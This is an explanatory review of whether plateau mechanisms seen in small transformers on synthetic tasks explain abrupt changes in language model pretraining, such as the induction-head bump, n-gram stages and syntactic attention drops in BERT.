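# Do plateau mechanisms found on synthetic tasks explain abrupt changes in language model pretraining?

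## What are loss plateaus, and what would it take to explain one?

A loss plateau is a stretch of training in which a neural network's loss, the number that measures its prediction error, barely falls before it drops quickly. Researchers have reported plateaus in several kinds of network since the 1990s. Much of the recent work studies small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, trained on artificial problems such as copying a sequence or adding numbers. This work has produced detailed accounts of what happens inside a network during a plateau. It is an open question how far those accounts apply to large language models, which learn from ordinary text, because text differs from these artificial problems in many ways that could matter.

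Loss plateaus are of interest partly for safety reasons. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that if abilities can form abruptly during training, dangerous ones can too. A developer who understood why a plateau ends might have some warning of such a change.

### How a language model learns

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one half gives 0.69 nats. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats, which is roughly the loss of such a model at the start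 of training. The training loss is the average over a large batch of positions.

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The training program draws a batch of sequences, computes the loss L, and works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights θ would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights a little the other way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where η is the learning rate. Pretraining is the long first phase of this process, on a large body of text. Engineers save checkpoints along the way, which are copies of the weights at one moment, so that researchers can later go back and see what the model could do at step 1,000 or step 10,000. The seed is the random number that fixes a run's initial weights, its data order or both. Repeating a run with other seeds helps to separate what belongs to the training set-up from the accidents of a single run.

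Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity.

A transformer has a vector for each position in the sequence, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the vector and adds its output to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its value at a given depth is the hidden state for that position.

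Two kinds of component write to the residual stream: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. For a position i, a head computes a weight A(i,j) for each available position j, multiplies a transformed copy of the hidden state at j by that weight, and adds up the results. This set of weights is the head's attention pattern. In a standard transformer, the weights are positive and sum to one. At the start of training, most heads have near-uniform attention. At the hundredth position, for example, each available token gets a weight of about 1/100, so the head writes little more than an average of the transformed hidden states so far. A head needs a far more concentrated pattern to do a specific job, such as fetching one earlier word.

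### A plateau on a small scale

A synthetic task is an artificial training problem with a known rule and a known best solution. One that researchers have used to study plateaus comes from Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. Each training sequence has sixteen random numbers between 1 and 16, then a separator, then sixteen outputs. The first output copies the first number. Every later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17, meaning the remainder after division by 17. A shortened version with four inputs would be

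5, 14, 9, 3, separator, 5, 2, 6, 12

since 5 + 14 = 19 leaves 2 and 14 + 9 = 23 leaves 6. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can learn the task perfectly. In the ideal attention pattern, each sum draws on exactly the two numbers that go into it.

The loss can stay level here while the model learns something useful. With no information about a particular sum, the best a model can do is spread its probability almost evenly over 17 values, for a loss of about 2.83 nats. Suppose the head now attends to one of the two right numbers, say the 14. The other number could still be anything from 1 to 16, so sixteen sums remain equally likely and the best possible loss is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Half of the right attention pattern therefore lowers the loss by only 0.06 nats, and the other half accounts for the remaining 2.77.

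Abrupt learning is a plateau followed by a sudden drop in training loss on fresh data. The plateau length is the number of steps, or the training time, from the start of training to that drop. Gopalani and Hu keep the data fresh by generating a new batch of 256 sequences at every step, so sequences almost never repeat. Memorising past examples would therefore not help the network, and training and test loss are nearly equal.

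Grokking looks similar on a graph but is a different phenomenon, because the training loss falls early instead of getting stuck as it does in abrupt learning. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on a fixed part of a finite table, such as half of all the divisions modulo 97, and tested them on the rest. In their best-known example, the network answered the training half almost perfectly within a thousand steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. The puzzle in grokking is why performance on new cases lags so far behind.

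Pretraining on a very large text dataset is closer to the fresh-data case. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list dataset size, weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero) and the number of passes over the data among the differences between grokking experiments and language model pretraining. They add that no study has shown that the quantitative conclusions about grokking transfer directly to pretraining at scale.

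### What synthetic tasks offer and what they leave out

A task like neighbouring sums is useful mainly because researchers know both the lowest achievable loss and the ideal attention pattern. The sixteen input numbers are random, so no model can do better than 2.77 nats on any of them, while the loss on every output can go to zero. At any training step, researchers can also measure how much of the network's attention is on the right positions. For ordinary text, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, let alone the best set of attention patterns.

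A program can also generate unlimited sequences and change one property of them at a time. The experiments need little compute. Power and colleagues note that theirs run quickly on a single graphics processor, and most of Gopalani and Hu's runs finish within a few hours on one. A university group can therefore train the same network repeatedly, with different seeds or with some component altered, which it could not do with a model that has hundreds of billions of weights.

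Synthetic tasks leave out much of language model pretraining. A synthetic task usually has one rule to learn, while a network trained on text learns thousands of partly independent skills at the same time, from spelling to arithmetic. Some are useful in every sentence and others once in a million words. A network stuck on one skill can keep improving at the others, so a plateau in that skill may not show up in the total loss. Word frequencies in text are also extremely uneven, whereas the sixteen input numbers are equally common.

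The networks differ too. Gopalani and Hu use a simplified "linear" attention in their main experiments to exclude one suspected cause of plateaus. It leaves out the softmax function, which makes the attention weights positive and sum to one. They report checks with standard attention and with more layers, but these models are still small. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine learning research should be done, criticises theoretical work for often relying on stylised models very different from frontier systems. Conversely, Simon and colleagues expect a theory that fits realistic deep learning to break down in many small, handcrafted cases, so a plateau mechanism could be real in a toy problem and still have no counterpart in a language model.

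### The induction head

To compare synthetic tasks with language model pretraining, it helps to have a skill that is simple enough to analyze and that language models also learn from text. The usual choice is the skill that an induction head performs. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. After one mention of "Ada Lovelace", a second "Ada" makes "Lovelace" likely, even if the name never occurred in the training data.

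Elhage and colleagues worked out how two attention heads in different layers do this:

1. A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Lovelace" now carries the extra information that the preceding token was "Ada".
2. A matching head, in the later layer, operates at the second "Ada". It gives high weight to positions whose stored preceding token is the same as the current token. "Lovelace" is such a position. The head copies "Lovelace" into the output and so raises its probability.

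Strictly, the term "induction head" refers only to the matching head, which needs the previous-token head's output to find a match. The previous-token head must therefore be in an earlier layer, so a transformer with a single ordinary attention layer cannot form this circuit.

The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues test for it by feeding a model the same random sequence of tokens twice in a row. They define an induction head as an attention head that attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more probable. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends to that token. Researchers can compute the score at successive checkpoints to find the circuit's emergence point, the training step or token count at which it first appears. In language models, the circuit appears during a short period early in pretraining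 called the induction bump.

In both the sums and the induction bump, a head must move from diffuse attention to a precise pattern, and the benefit depends on two things being in place together. These similarities suggest that the induction bump may be the end of the same kind of plateau.

### Four tests for a synthetic explanation

A mechanism found on a synthetic task explains an event in text pretraining if it passes four tests:

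1. The text model shows the same observable signs, in its loss, its outputs and its internal states.
2. The same cause is at work, and an intervention on that cause during training moves the event.
3. The timing depends in the same way on the data, the context length (how many tokens the model can draw on) and the size of the model.
4. The mechanism correctly predicts the event before anyone has observed it.

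Matching signs are the easiest of these to collect but the weakest evidence, because very different mechanisms produce the same curve. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) compares three older theories that each produce long plateaus and rapid drops. In the first, swapping two neurons leaves the network's output unchanged, and this symmetry creates regions of weight space where progress is slow. The second comes from networks without any nonlinearity, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. The third applies to extremely wide networks that behave almost like linear models, where the pace of learning depends on the inputs alone. Berthier and colleagues write that the three "do not agree on the basic mechanism", and a researcher with only a loss curve could not choose between them. Changing the target outputs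 while keeping the inputs fixed would help, because this should change the time scales under the correlation theory but not under the wide-network theory.

Saddles give a mathematical reason why this shape is so common. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Suppose the loss near the saddle is L₀ − ½λx², where x is the distance travelled in that direction and λ is a positive constant. Gradient descent in small steps then makes x grow exponentially, as x₀e^(λt), where x₀ is the starting distance and t is the training time. If x₀ is 0.001, x takes a time of about 6.9/λ to reach 1. Halfway through that time, x is only about 0.03, and the loss has fallen by a thousandth of the amount it will have fallen when x reaches 1. A graph of the loss therefore shows a plateau followed by a sudden drop, even though x grows at the same relative rate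 throughout.

Any process in which a small useful quantity speeds up its own growth will look much the same. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes whole training runs as moving from one saddle to the next, with plateaus in between. It notes that formal results exist only for certain settings, such as linear networks and two-layer networks on specific data.

The absence of a visible plateau can also mislead. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, recount that work in the 1990s traced plateaus to network structure, which led researchers to consider them inevitable, yet later practitioners seldom saw any. Yoshida and Okada's analysis of a small model suggests that the statistics of the data explain this. As the scale of the inputs shrinks, the plateau grows longer but also lower, until it is hard to notice.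 If so, the old mechanism could still be operating in a network whose loss curve shows nothing unusual. This is another reason the third test covers dependence on data. A mechanism established on one kind of input may have quite different visible effects on another.

The intervention test is hard to pass because many things change together early in pretraining, often including the learning rate, which engineers commonly raise over the first steps. Two changes that coincide may share a cause or be unrelated. Olsson and colleagues say their own evidence on large models is mainly correlational and could be confounded.

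Testing whether the formation of a component causes an ability requires intervening during training. Barez and colleagues explain that switching off the component in the finished model shows only that it is necessary at that checkpoint. One design they describe is the forked run, in which researchers continue training several times from the same checkpoint, change one factor in each run, and compare the outcomes. If slow learning of attention patterns causes a plateau, supplying the right pattern should shorten it and weakening that pattern should lengthen it. Supplying some other part of the network ready-made should have much less effect. For the explanation to extend to language models trained on text, the corresponding change must also shift the corresponding event in their training.

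Checking whether plateaus depend on training conditions in the same way in synthetic tasks and language models catches coincidences that a single successful intervention would miss. Suppose that on a synthetic task the plateau length doubles whenever the sequences become twice as long. If doubling a language model's context length doesn't change when its induction heads emerge, then either the mechanism is different or something in text cancels the effect, and anyone defending the synthetic account has to identify what does. The same comparison applies to how often sequences repeat in the training data, and to the number of layers and heads.

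Predicting an abrupt change before it happens is the strictest test of an explanation, and the one that matters for anticipating new abilities. Simon and colleagues want theories of deep learning to make quantitative predictions that measurement could prove wrong, and to state where they stop applying. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence about early warning signs is retrospective: researchers study a completed mechanism, devise a measure of its progress, and then find that the measure rises in checkpoints they already have. To make a real forecast, researchers would fix the formula and its constants on synthetic runs, then predict the token count at which the change will occur in a text run that has not started, with a margin of error. They would also need several seeds, since the change can come early or late by chance in a single run.

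## What happens at the induction bump?

Olsson and colleagues documented the induction bump by tracking 34 language models through training. Most were small, with one to six layers, and some of these had attention heads but no MLPs, which makes them easier to analyse. Six were full-scale models, the largest with 13 billion weights. Each model had only one training run, and models that shared a dataset read the same text in the same order, so the study couldn't measure how much the bump varies between seeds.

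### Changes during the bump

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Their in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a better score is more negative. Later papers flip the sign, as the figures here do, so that the score is a gain. Early in training the gain is below 0.15 nats. It rises to about 0.4 nats in a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and stays there for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

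The prefix-matching scores of some heads rise sharply in the same window, which means that induction heads are forming. The total loss also falls visibly faster for a while. Most new skills would change the total loss far too little to notice, so a visible change suggests that the model's predictions are changing on a large share of text.

The losses on individual tokens are a further sign. Olsson and colleagues recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, then projected these lists of losses onto the two directions in which they varied most. Each model traces a path across the resulting plane as it trains, and the path turns sharply during the window. The model is therefore improving on different tokens than before, and getting worse on some.

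One-layer models form no induction heads, their in-context learning score stays low, and their loss curve has no bump. In small models, the loss curves of deeper networks first diverge from the one-layer curve at the bump.

A typical loss curve falls steeply at first and then ever more gently. Olsson and colleagues found that the induction bump is the only part of training where the curve steepens again. The loss was already falling when this happened, so the total loss of a language model may have no plateau before its induction heads form. The in-context learning score looks more like the synthetic curves, because it stays low and then jumps. A comparison with synthetic tasks should therefore start from this score, or from the loss on tokens that an induction head can predict.

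Olsson and colleagues showed which tokens those are by comparing a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book before and after the bump. The name "The Dursleys", which is four tokens long, occurs several times. After the bump, the model is much better at predicting the last token, "leys", because it can copy from the earlier occurrences. It gets worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because both previous uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley" and the model now predicts "Dursley" again. Copying explains this mistake, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

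### Moving the bump and removing the heads

These changes could all coincide without induction heads causing any of them. To test for causation, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction heads easier to form.

An attention head decides where to attend by comparing two kinds of vector. The current position supplies a query, and each available position supplies a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, the key at "Lovelace" matches the second "Ada" only if it carries information about the preceding word, which normally takes a previous-token head. The altered architecture, which Olsson and colleagues call "smeared key", supplies this information directly by mixing each key with the one before:

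new k(j) = σ(α) k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) k(j−1)

Here k(j) is the key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps α to a number between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is close to 0, the key at "Lovelace" is nearly the key of "Ada", and a single head can perform induction by itself.

With this change, one-layer models went through the bump and gained in-context learning, and two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models did. This is good evidence that the need for a previous-token head delays the bump in small models. The change in one-layer models was still abrupt even though the induction head no longer depended on a head in an earlier layer, so coordination between layers can't fully explain the bump.

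Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models one at a time, making more than 50,000 removals. For each removal, they ran the full model and saved its attention patterns, then ran it again with those patterns fixed and one head's output set to zero. Fixing the patterns kept the removal from changing where later heads attended. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads, from the start of the bump to the end of training. Removing most of the other heads raised the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model with weaker ordinary predictions can improve more by using context.

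*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* treats the same experiment as only suggestive for small models with MLPs, because MLPs can combine the outputs of several heads in complicated ways. It reports no head removals for the full-scale models. The compute needed to test the removal of every head grows with the number of weights to the power of about 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much.

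In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones. A perfect previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference that removing the previous-token head would cause. A simple induction pattern recovered about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row added another 10%. The standard description of the circuit is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but leaves out part of what a real induction head does.

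### Other possible causes

For the full-scale models, the claim that everything changes together is based on few checkpoints. Each model has only 14 or 15, and the number of training steps doubles from one checkpoint to the next. The four smaller full-scale models have only one checkpoint between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, at about 4.3 billion. Two changes a billion tokens apart could easily look simultaneous. The small models have 200 checkpoints each, so their timing is much more reliable. Their bump comes at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

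The learning rate may also influence the bump. In the small models, it rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the bump. One-layer models trained on the same schedule had no bump, so a rising learning rate isn't enough to produce one, but it may affect the timing.

Olsson and colleagues take the possibility of a shared cause more seriously. The model may be learning at this point to pass information between layers, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. In-context learning would then improve as induction heads form, but depend on them only in part. The one-layer smeared-key model is evidence against this explanation for small models, since it goes through the change without a second layer. But a large model has far more heads and may form other combinations of them that a small model has too few heads to form.

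The steady score of 0.4 nats after the bump is also hard to interpret. It is about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Large models predict every position better, but they gain most of this advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and the score subtracts it out. The mechanism behind the score could also change while the score stays constant. As training goes on, the loss at the 50th token falls, and improving on that lower loss by another 0.4 nats may take more sophisticated skills.

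### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Despite these doubts, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large models. They had found heads in their largest model that copied random sequences, as induction heads do, but also handled more abstract patterns. One attended to the matching words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lists in which a month and an animal were labelled 0, a colour and an animal 2, and so on. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, even when the words differed.

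The dispute that followed is partly about what in-context learning means. Olsson and colleagues meant any fall in loss later in the context. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model has to do the next one. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested for both kinds of learning in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

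They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. To find function vector heads, they took a prompt with examples, such as countries and their capitals, and shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. If this made the correct answer much more probable, the head had a high function vector score.

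Removing function vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, particularly in larger models. Removing induction heads did some damage, but induction scores and function vector scores are correlated, so some of the heads removed as induction heads also carried task information. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little harm as removing random heads. In models above 345 million weights, however, the in-context learning score depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, though the difference shrank with size.

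This explains much of the disagreement and why earlier removal experiments pointed towards induction heads. In one experiment by Crosbie and Shutova, removing a small share of induction heads cut the gains from examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks (cited in Sabry and Belz, 2025, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*). Yin and Steinhardt suspect that such results come from heads that do both jobs.

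Induction heads still matter a great deal when the task involves repeated tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences from context alone. Removing all induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights performed badly without its induction heads but stayed above chance.

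How much a language model relies on induction heads also depends on how it acquires its layers. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with one that grew by duplicating its layers during training and one that applied the same block of layers repeatedly. Removing the strongest induction heads hurt few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

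Yin and Steinhardt also looked at when the two kinds of head appear, using eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000, or about 2 billion tokens, which fits the window that Olsson and colleagues found. Function vector heads emerged at around step 16,000 and then strengthened gradually. Many of them started with high induction scores, which later declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

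Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some induction heads seem to turn into function vector heads during training. Learning induction heads may make the more complex function vector heads easier to learn. Or the heads that seem to change type may combine induction with something else, so their induction scores fall as their attention is divided among more tasks. Yin and Steinhardt note that the second explanation fits poorly with the finding that removing function vector heads with low induction scores hurts performance. To test the first, they suggest suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

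### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran such an experiment on a model with 1 billion weights in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). In their method, HAPAX, the model trains on ordinary text, but a token doesn't count towards the loss if it has already followed the same token earlier in the context. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" twice, for example, the second "Lovelace" doesn't count. This rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens, which gives an idea of how much of ordinary text an induction head could help predict.

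Şahin and colleagues compared the result with a standard model trained with the same seed and data. They tested few-shot learning with five examples per prompt. In "abstractive" tasks, such as naming a country's capital, the model must produce the answer itself, while in "extractive" tasks it picks the answer out of the prompt.

| Measure | Standard model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
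| Heads (of 128) whose prefix-matching score ever exceeds 80% | 12 | 1 |
| Extractive example: pick the first of five words | 95.6% | 17.1% |
| Abstractive tasks, average of 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same tasks, with the correct answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The abrupt change disappeared. The few remaining prefix-matching heads developed gradually over about 1,800 steps, and six of the ten strongest made the matching token less probable instead of copying it. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random was almost as good at repeating sequences as the standard model, so a general loss of training signal does not explain the difference.

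Abstractive few-shot learning hardly changed on average, and it began at about the same point in training. The last row of the table suggests that some of the standard model's success came from copying answers. On sentiment classification, for example, it scored 64.6% on ordinary prompts but only 2.7% when none of the examples had the correct label. The HAPAX model scored 17.4% and 36.8%, respectively. Function vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model and still mattered for abstractive tasks. A sudden wave of induction heads is therefore not a necessary stepping stone, but one strong prefix-matching head remained, so a weaker form of the idea could still be right.

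The experiment also shows that the sudden rise in the in-context learning score observed by Olsson and colleagues is mainly a rise in copying. In the standard model the score jumped as usual, while in the HAPAX model it got worse over training. Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the score using only positions where copying would not give the right token. The standard model no longer showed a jump, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

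The main comparison behind these results uses one seed, though two further seeds and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. Accuracy on many tasks was low for both models, so it is unclear how harder kinds of few-shot learning would fare. A stricter version, which also excluded pairs of merely similar tokens, cut average abstractive accuracy to 10.9%. But it excluded more than half of the training tokens and probably removed useful signal unrelated to copying.

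*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) achieved finer control in a much smaller model, with 3 million parameters. It estimates how each attention head would respond if a given token in the training data counted slightly more. One of the main patterns in these estimates links tokens that follow an induction pattern to the heads of the induction circuit. Giving such tokens more weight in training made the circuit form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented its formation.

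These two studies come close to meeting the intervention test for a cause of the bump, which in this case is that copying is useful in natural text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) supports the same cause. Its models with 1.7 billion weights and a built-in copying component formed only 4 induction heads on a test with sequences of 128 tokens, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. These results don't explain why the heads take a billion tokens or more to appear and then form quickly. Almost any plateau mechanism would predict that a skill fails to develop when the model gains nothing from it.

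More copying in the training data doesn't reliably improve few-shot learning either. Sabry and Belz inserted short sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. At first, these sequences came before about half of the natural examples, but that share fell steadily to zero. Induction heads became more active, but scores on standard few-shot benchmarks hardly changed (24.3 against 24.2 at best in the largest models). On simpler tasks such as capitalising a word, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone. Removing the strongest induction heads also harmed that model more than the models trained with extra copying, which seem to spread the work over more heads. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), installing a trained induction circuit in a new model gave it an early lead that mostly vanished with further training.

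Other kinds of in-context learning arrive far later than the bump. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, gave models prompts that define endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak", and an example shows that "big one zud" becomes "zud-or-um". The model has to say what "big many wug" becomes. Copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um", while applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak". In the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-2, somewhere between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, the word "many" in the question began to influence the choice more than the misleading example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write out the correct form unaided only at about 3.6 trillion. It could copy the parts of the answer hundreds of billions of tokens before it could reliably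 combine them.

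## What other plateaus and slowdowns occur early in pretraining?

Language models also change in other ways around the time of the induction bump. In the first few billion tokens, they go from relying on word frequencies to using longer patterns, and some form attention heads that track grammar. Progress can also stall because the training steps are too large, or slow down because training examples pull the weights in opposite directions. Only the stall caused by large steps is clearly a flat plateau in the total loss, and better attention patterns would not fix it.

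### From word frequencies to longer sequences

A language model first learns something close to simple counts from text. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using only how often each sequence of n tokens occurs in the training text. A unigram model (n = 1) uses no context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model (n = 2) uses the current token, so it gives "York" a high probability after "New".

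Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a transformer with 124 million weights five times, with different seeds, on 5.1 billion tokens of English text. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and compared each checkpoint's predictions with those of n-gram models built from the same text. The transformer's predictions were most similar to the unigram model's around step 1,000, after 33 million tokens. Their similarity to those of the 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

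The total loss fell smoothly throughout, but the losses on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these jumps were surprisingly consistent across runs. The total loss therefore does not show the change in behaviour when the model moves from one n-gram stage to the next.

The same order appears in networks without attention heads. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They also trained a transformer, Mamba and RWKV on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. Mamba and RWKV carry information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier positions. All three kinds of network went through the n-gram stages in order. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that any two of these models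 gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

Michaelov and colleagues found that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context accounted for up to 98% of the variation in those probabilities. As a model's probabilities got closer to those of the longer n-grams, they moved away from those of the shorter ones, and they moved further away in larger models.

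These results make it unlikely that attention sets the order of the stages. The order more plausibly comes from the text, where each short sequence recurs far more often than each long one, so the model has many more chances to learn it. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* reports a similar progression, in which transformers trained on natural language learn interactions among a few tokens before interactions among more.

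In a transformer, slow learning of attention patterns could still delay the trigram stage and those after it, but not the unigram and bigram stages. Unigram and bigram predictions need nothing beyond the current token, which is already in the hidden state at that position. Trigram predictions also need the previous token, which an attention head has to bring in, and a head with near-uniform attention does this badly.

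### Stages that the loss curve hides

The n-gram comparison works because researchers knew what to look for. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find stages without choosing in advance which skills to measure. They used the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely the weights can move from their current values without raising the loss.

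To define it, take weights at a local minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. (The full formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) With a single weight w and a loss of w², the settings within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks that range 100 times. With a loss of w⁴, λ is 1/4 and the range shrinks only 10 times. If w has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. A model with a low coefficient has many directions in which its weights hardly matter, so λ also serves as a measure of how complex the model is.

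Hoogland and colleagues estimate λ for a real network by sampling weight settings near a checkpoint, favoring those with low loss, and measuring how far their average loss exceeds the checkpoint's. The estimate is low if low-loss settings are easy to find nearby.

They did this throughout the training of a language model with about 3 million weights, two attention layers and no MLPs. They marked a stage boundary wherever the curve of λ briefly levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the model.

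| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions came close to bigram frequencies |
| 900–6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common 3- and 4-token sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

When λ levels off, the model's complexity temporarily stops changing, but the loss can keep falling, so these periods are not loss plateaus. Runs with other seeds went through similar stages.

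During the second stage, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same part of the residual stream, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. An account based only on attention patterns would therefore leave out this early part of the circuit's formation.

Hoogland and colleagues found a partial parallel in a transformer with about 50,000 weights, trained to infer a hidden linear rule from examples in its context. It first learned to always predict zero, the best prediction that ignores the examples, and only then began to use them. In both settings, the model first learned what it could without the wider context. They also note that transformers trained on synthetic Markov chains, where each token depends only on the last few, follow a similar progression.

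The coefficient can be used to detect when a model changes, but it doesn't explain why. It is defined at a local minimum, and a model partway through training is usually not at one, though Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates. They call for further work on whether changes in λ cause changes in structure. There is also no explanation for why λ fell while the previous-token heads were forming, which suggests that the model became simpler as it built part of a new circuit.

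### Grammar in masked language models

A masked language model such as BERT learns to fill in hidden tokens, usually 15% of a passage, using the words on both sides, rather than to predict the next token. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained a standard 12-layer BERT model on books and Wikipedia with three seeds. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Of the early events in text training described here, this drop looks most like abrupt learning on a synthetic task.

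The drop began as attention heads came to specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one head might link nouns to their adjectives and another verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by how often the word a head attended to most was the correct grammatical partner. This score rose sharply at the start of the drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling.

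Accuracy on BLiMP, a grammar test, began to rise sharply shortly afterwards. The test has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence with "himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

To find out whether the attention structure was responsible, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss:

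L = L(BERT) + λ Σ γ(i,j)

The sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i,j) is the strongest attention any head gives from word i to word j plus the strongest any head gives from j to i. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. (This λ is unrelated to the local learning coefficient.)

| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar accuracy, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar accuracy, step 300,000 |
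|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later jump in grammar accuracy clearly occurred. This is good evidence that the later jump depends on the earlier one, or on something closely tied to it. Each setting had only three seeds, and the standard errors on grammar accuracy reach 5 percentage points, but the gap appears at both checkpoints. Comparing finished models would not have revealed the link, because across 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the syntactic attention score and either the loss or grammar accuracy.

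The rest of the experiment fits less well with a simple account in which the loss stays high until the right attention pattern appears. Rewarding syntactic attention lowered the loss early on but left it much higher at the end. Penalising syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps made the jump earlier and larger than in an ordinary run, although that account would predict a delay. Longer penalties did delay and weaken the jump, and sufficiently long ones prevented it.

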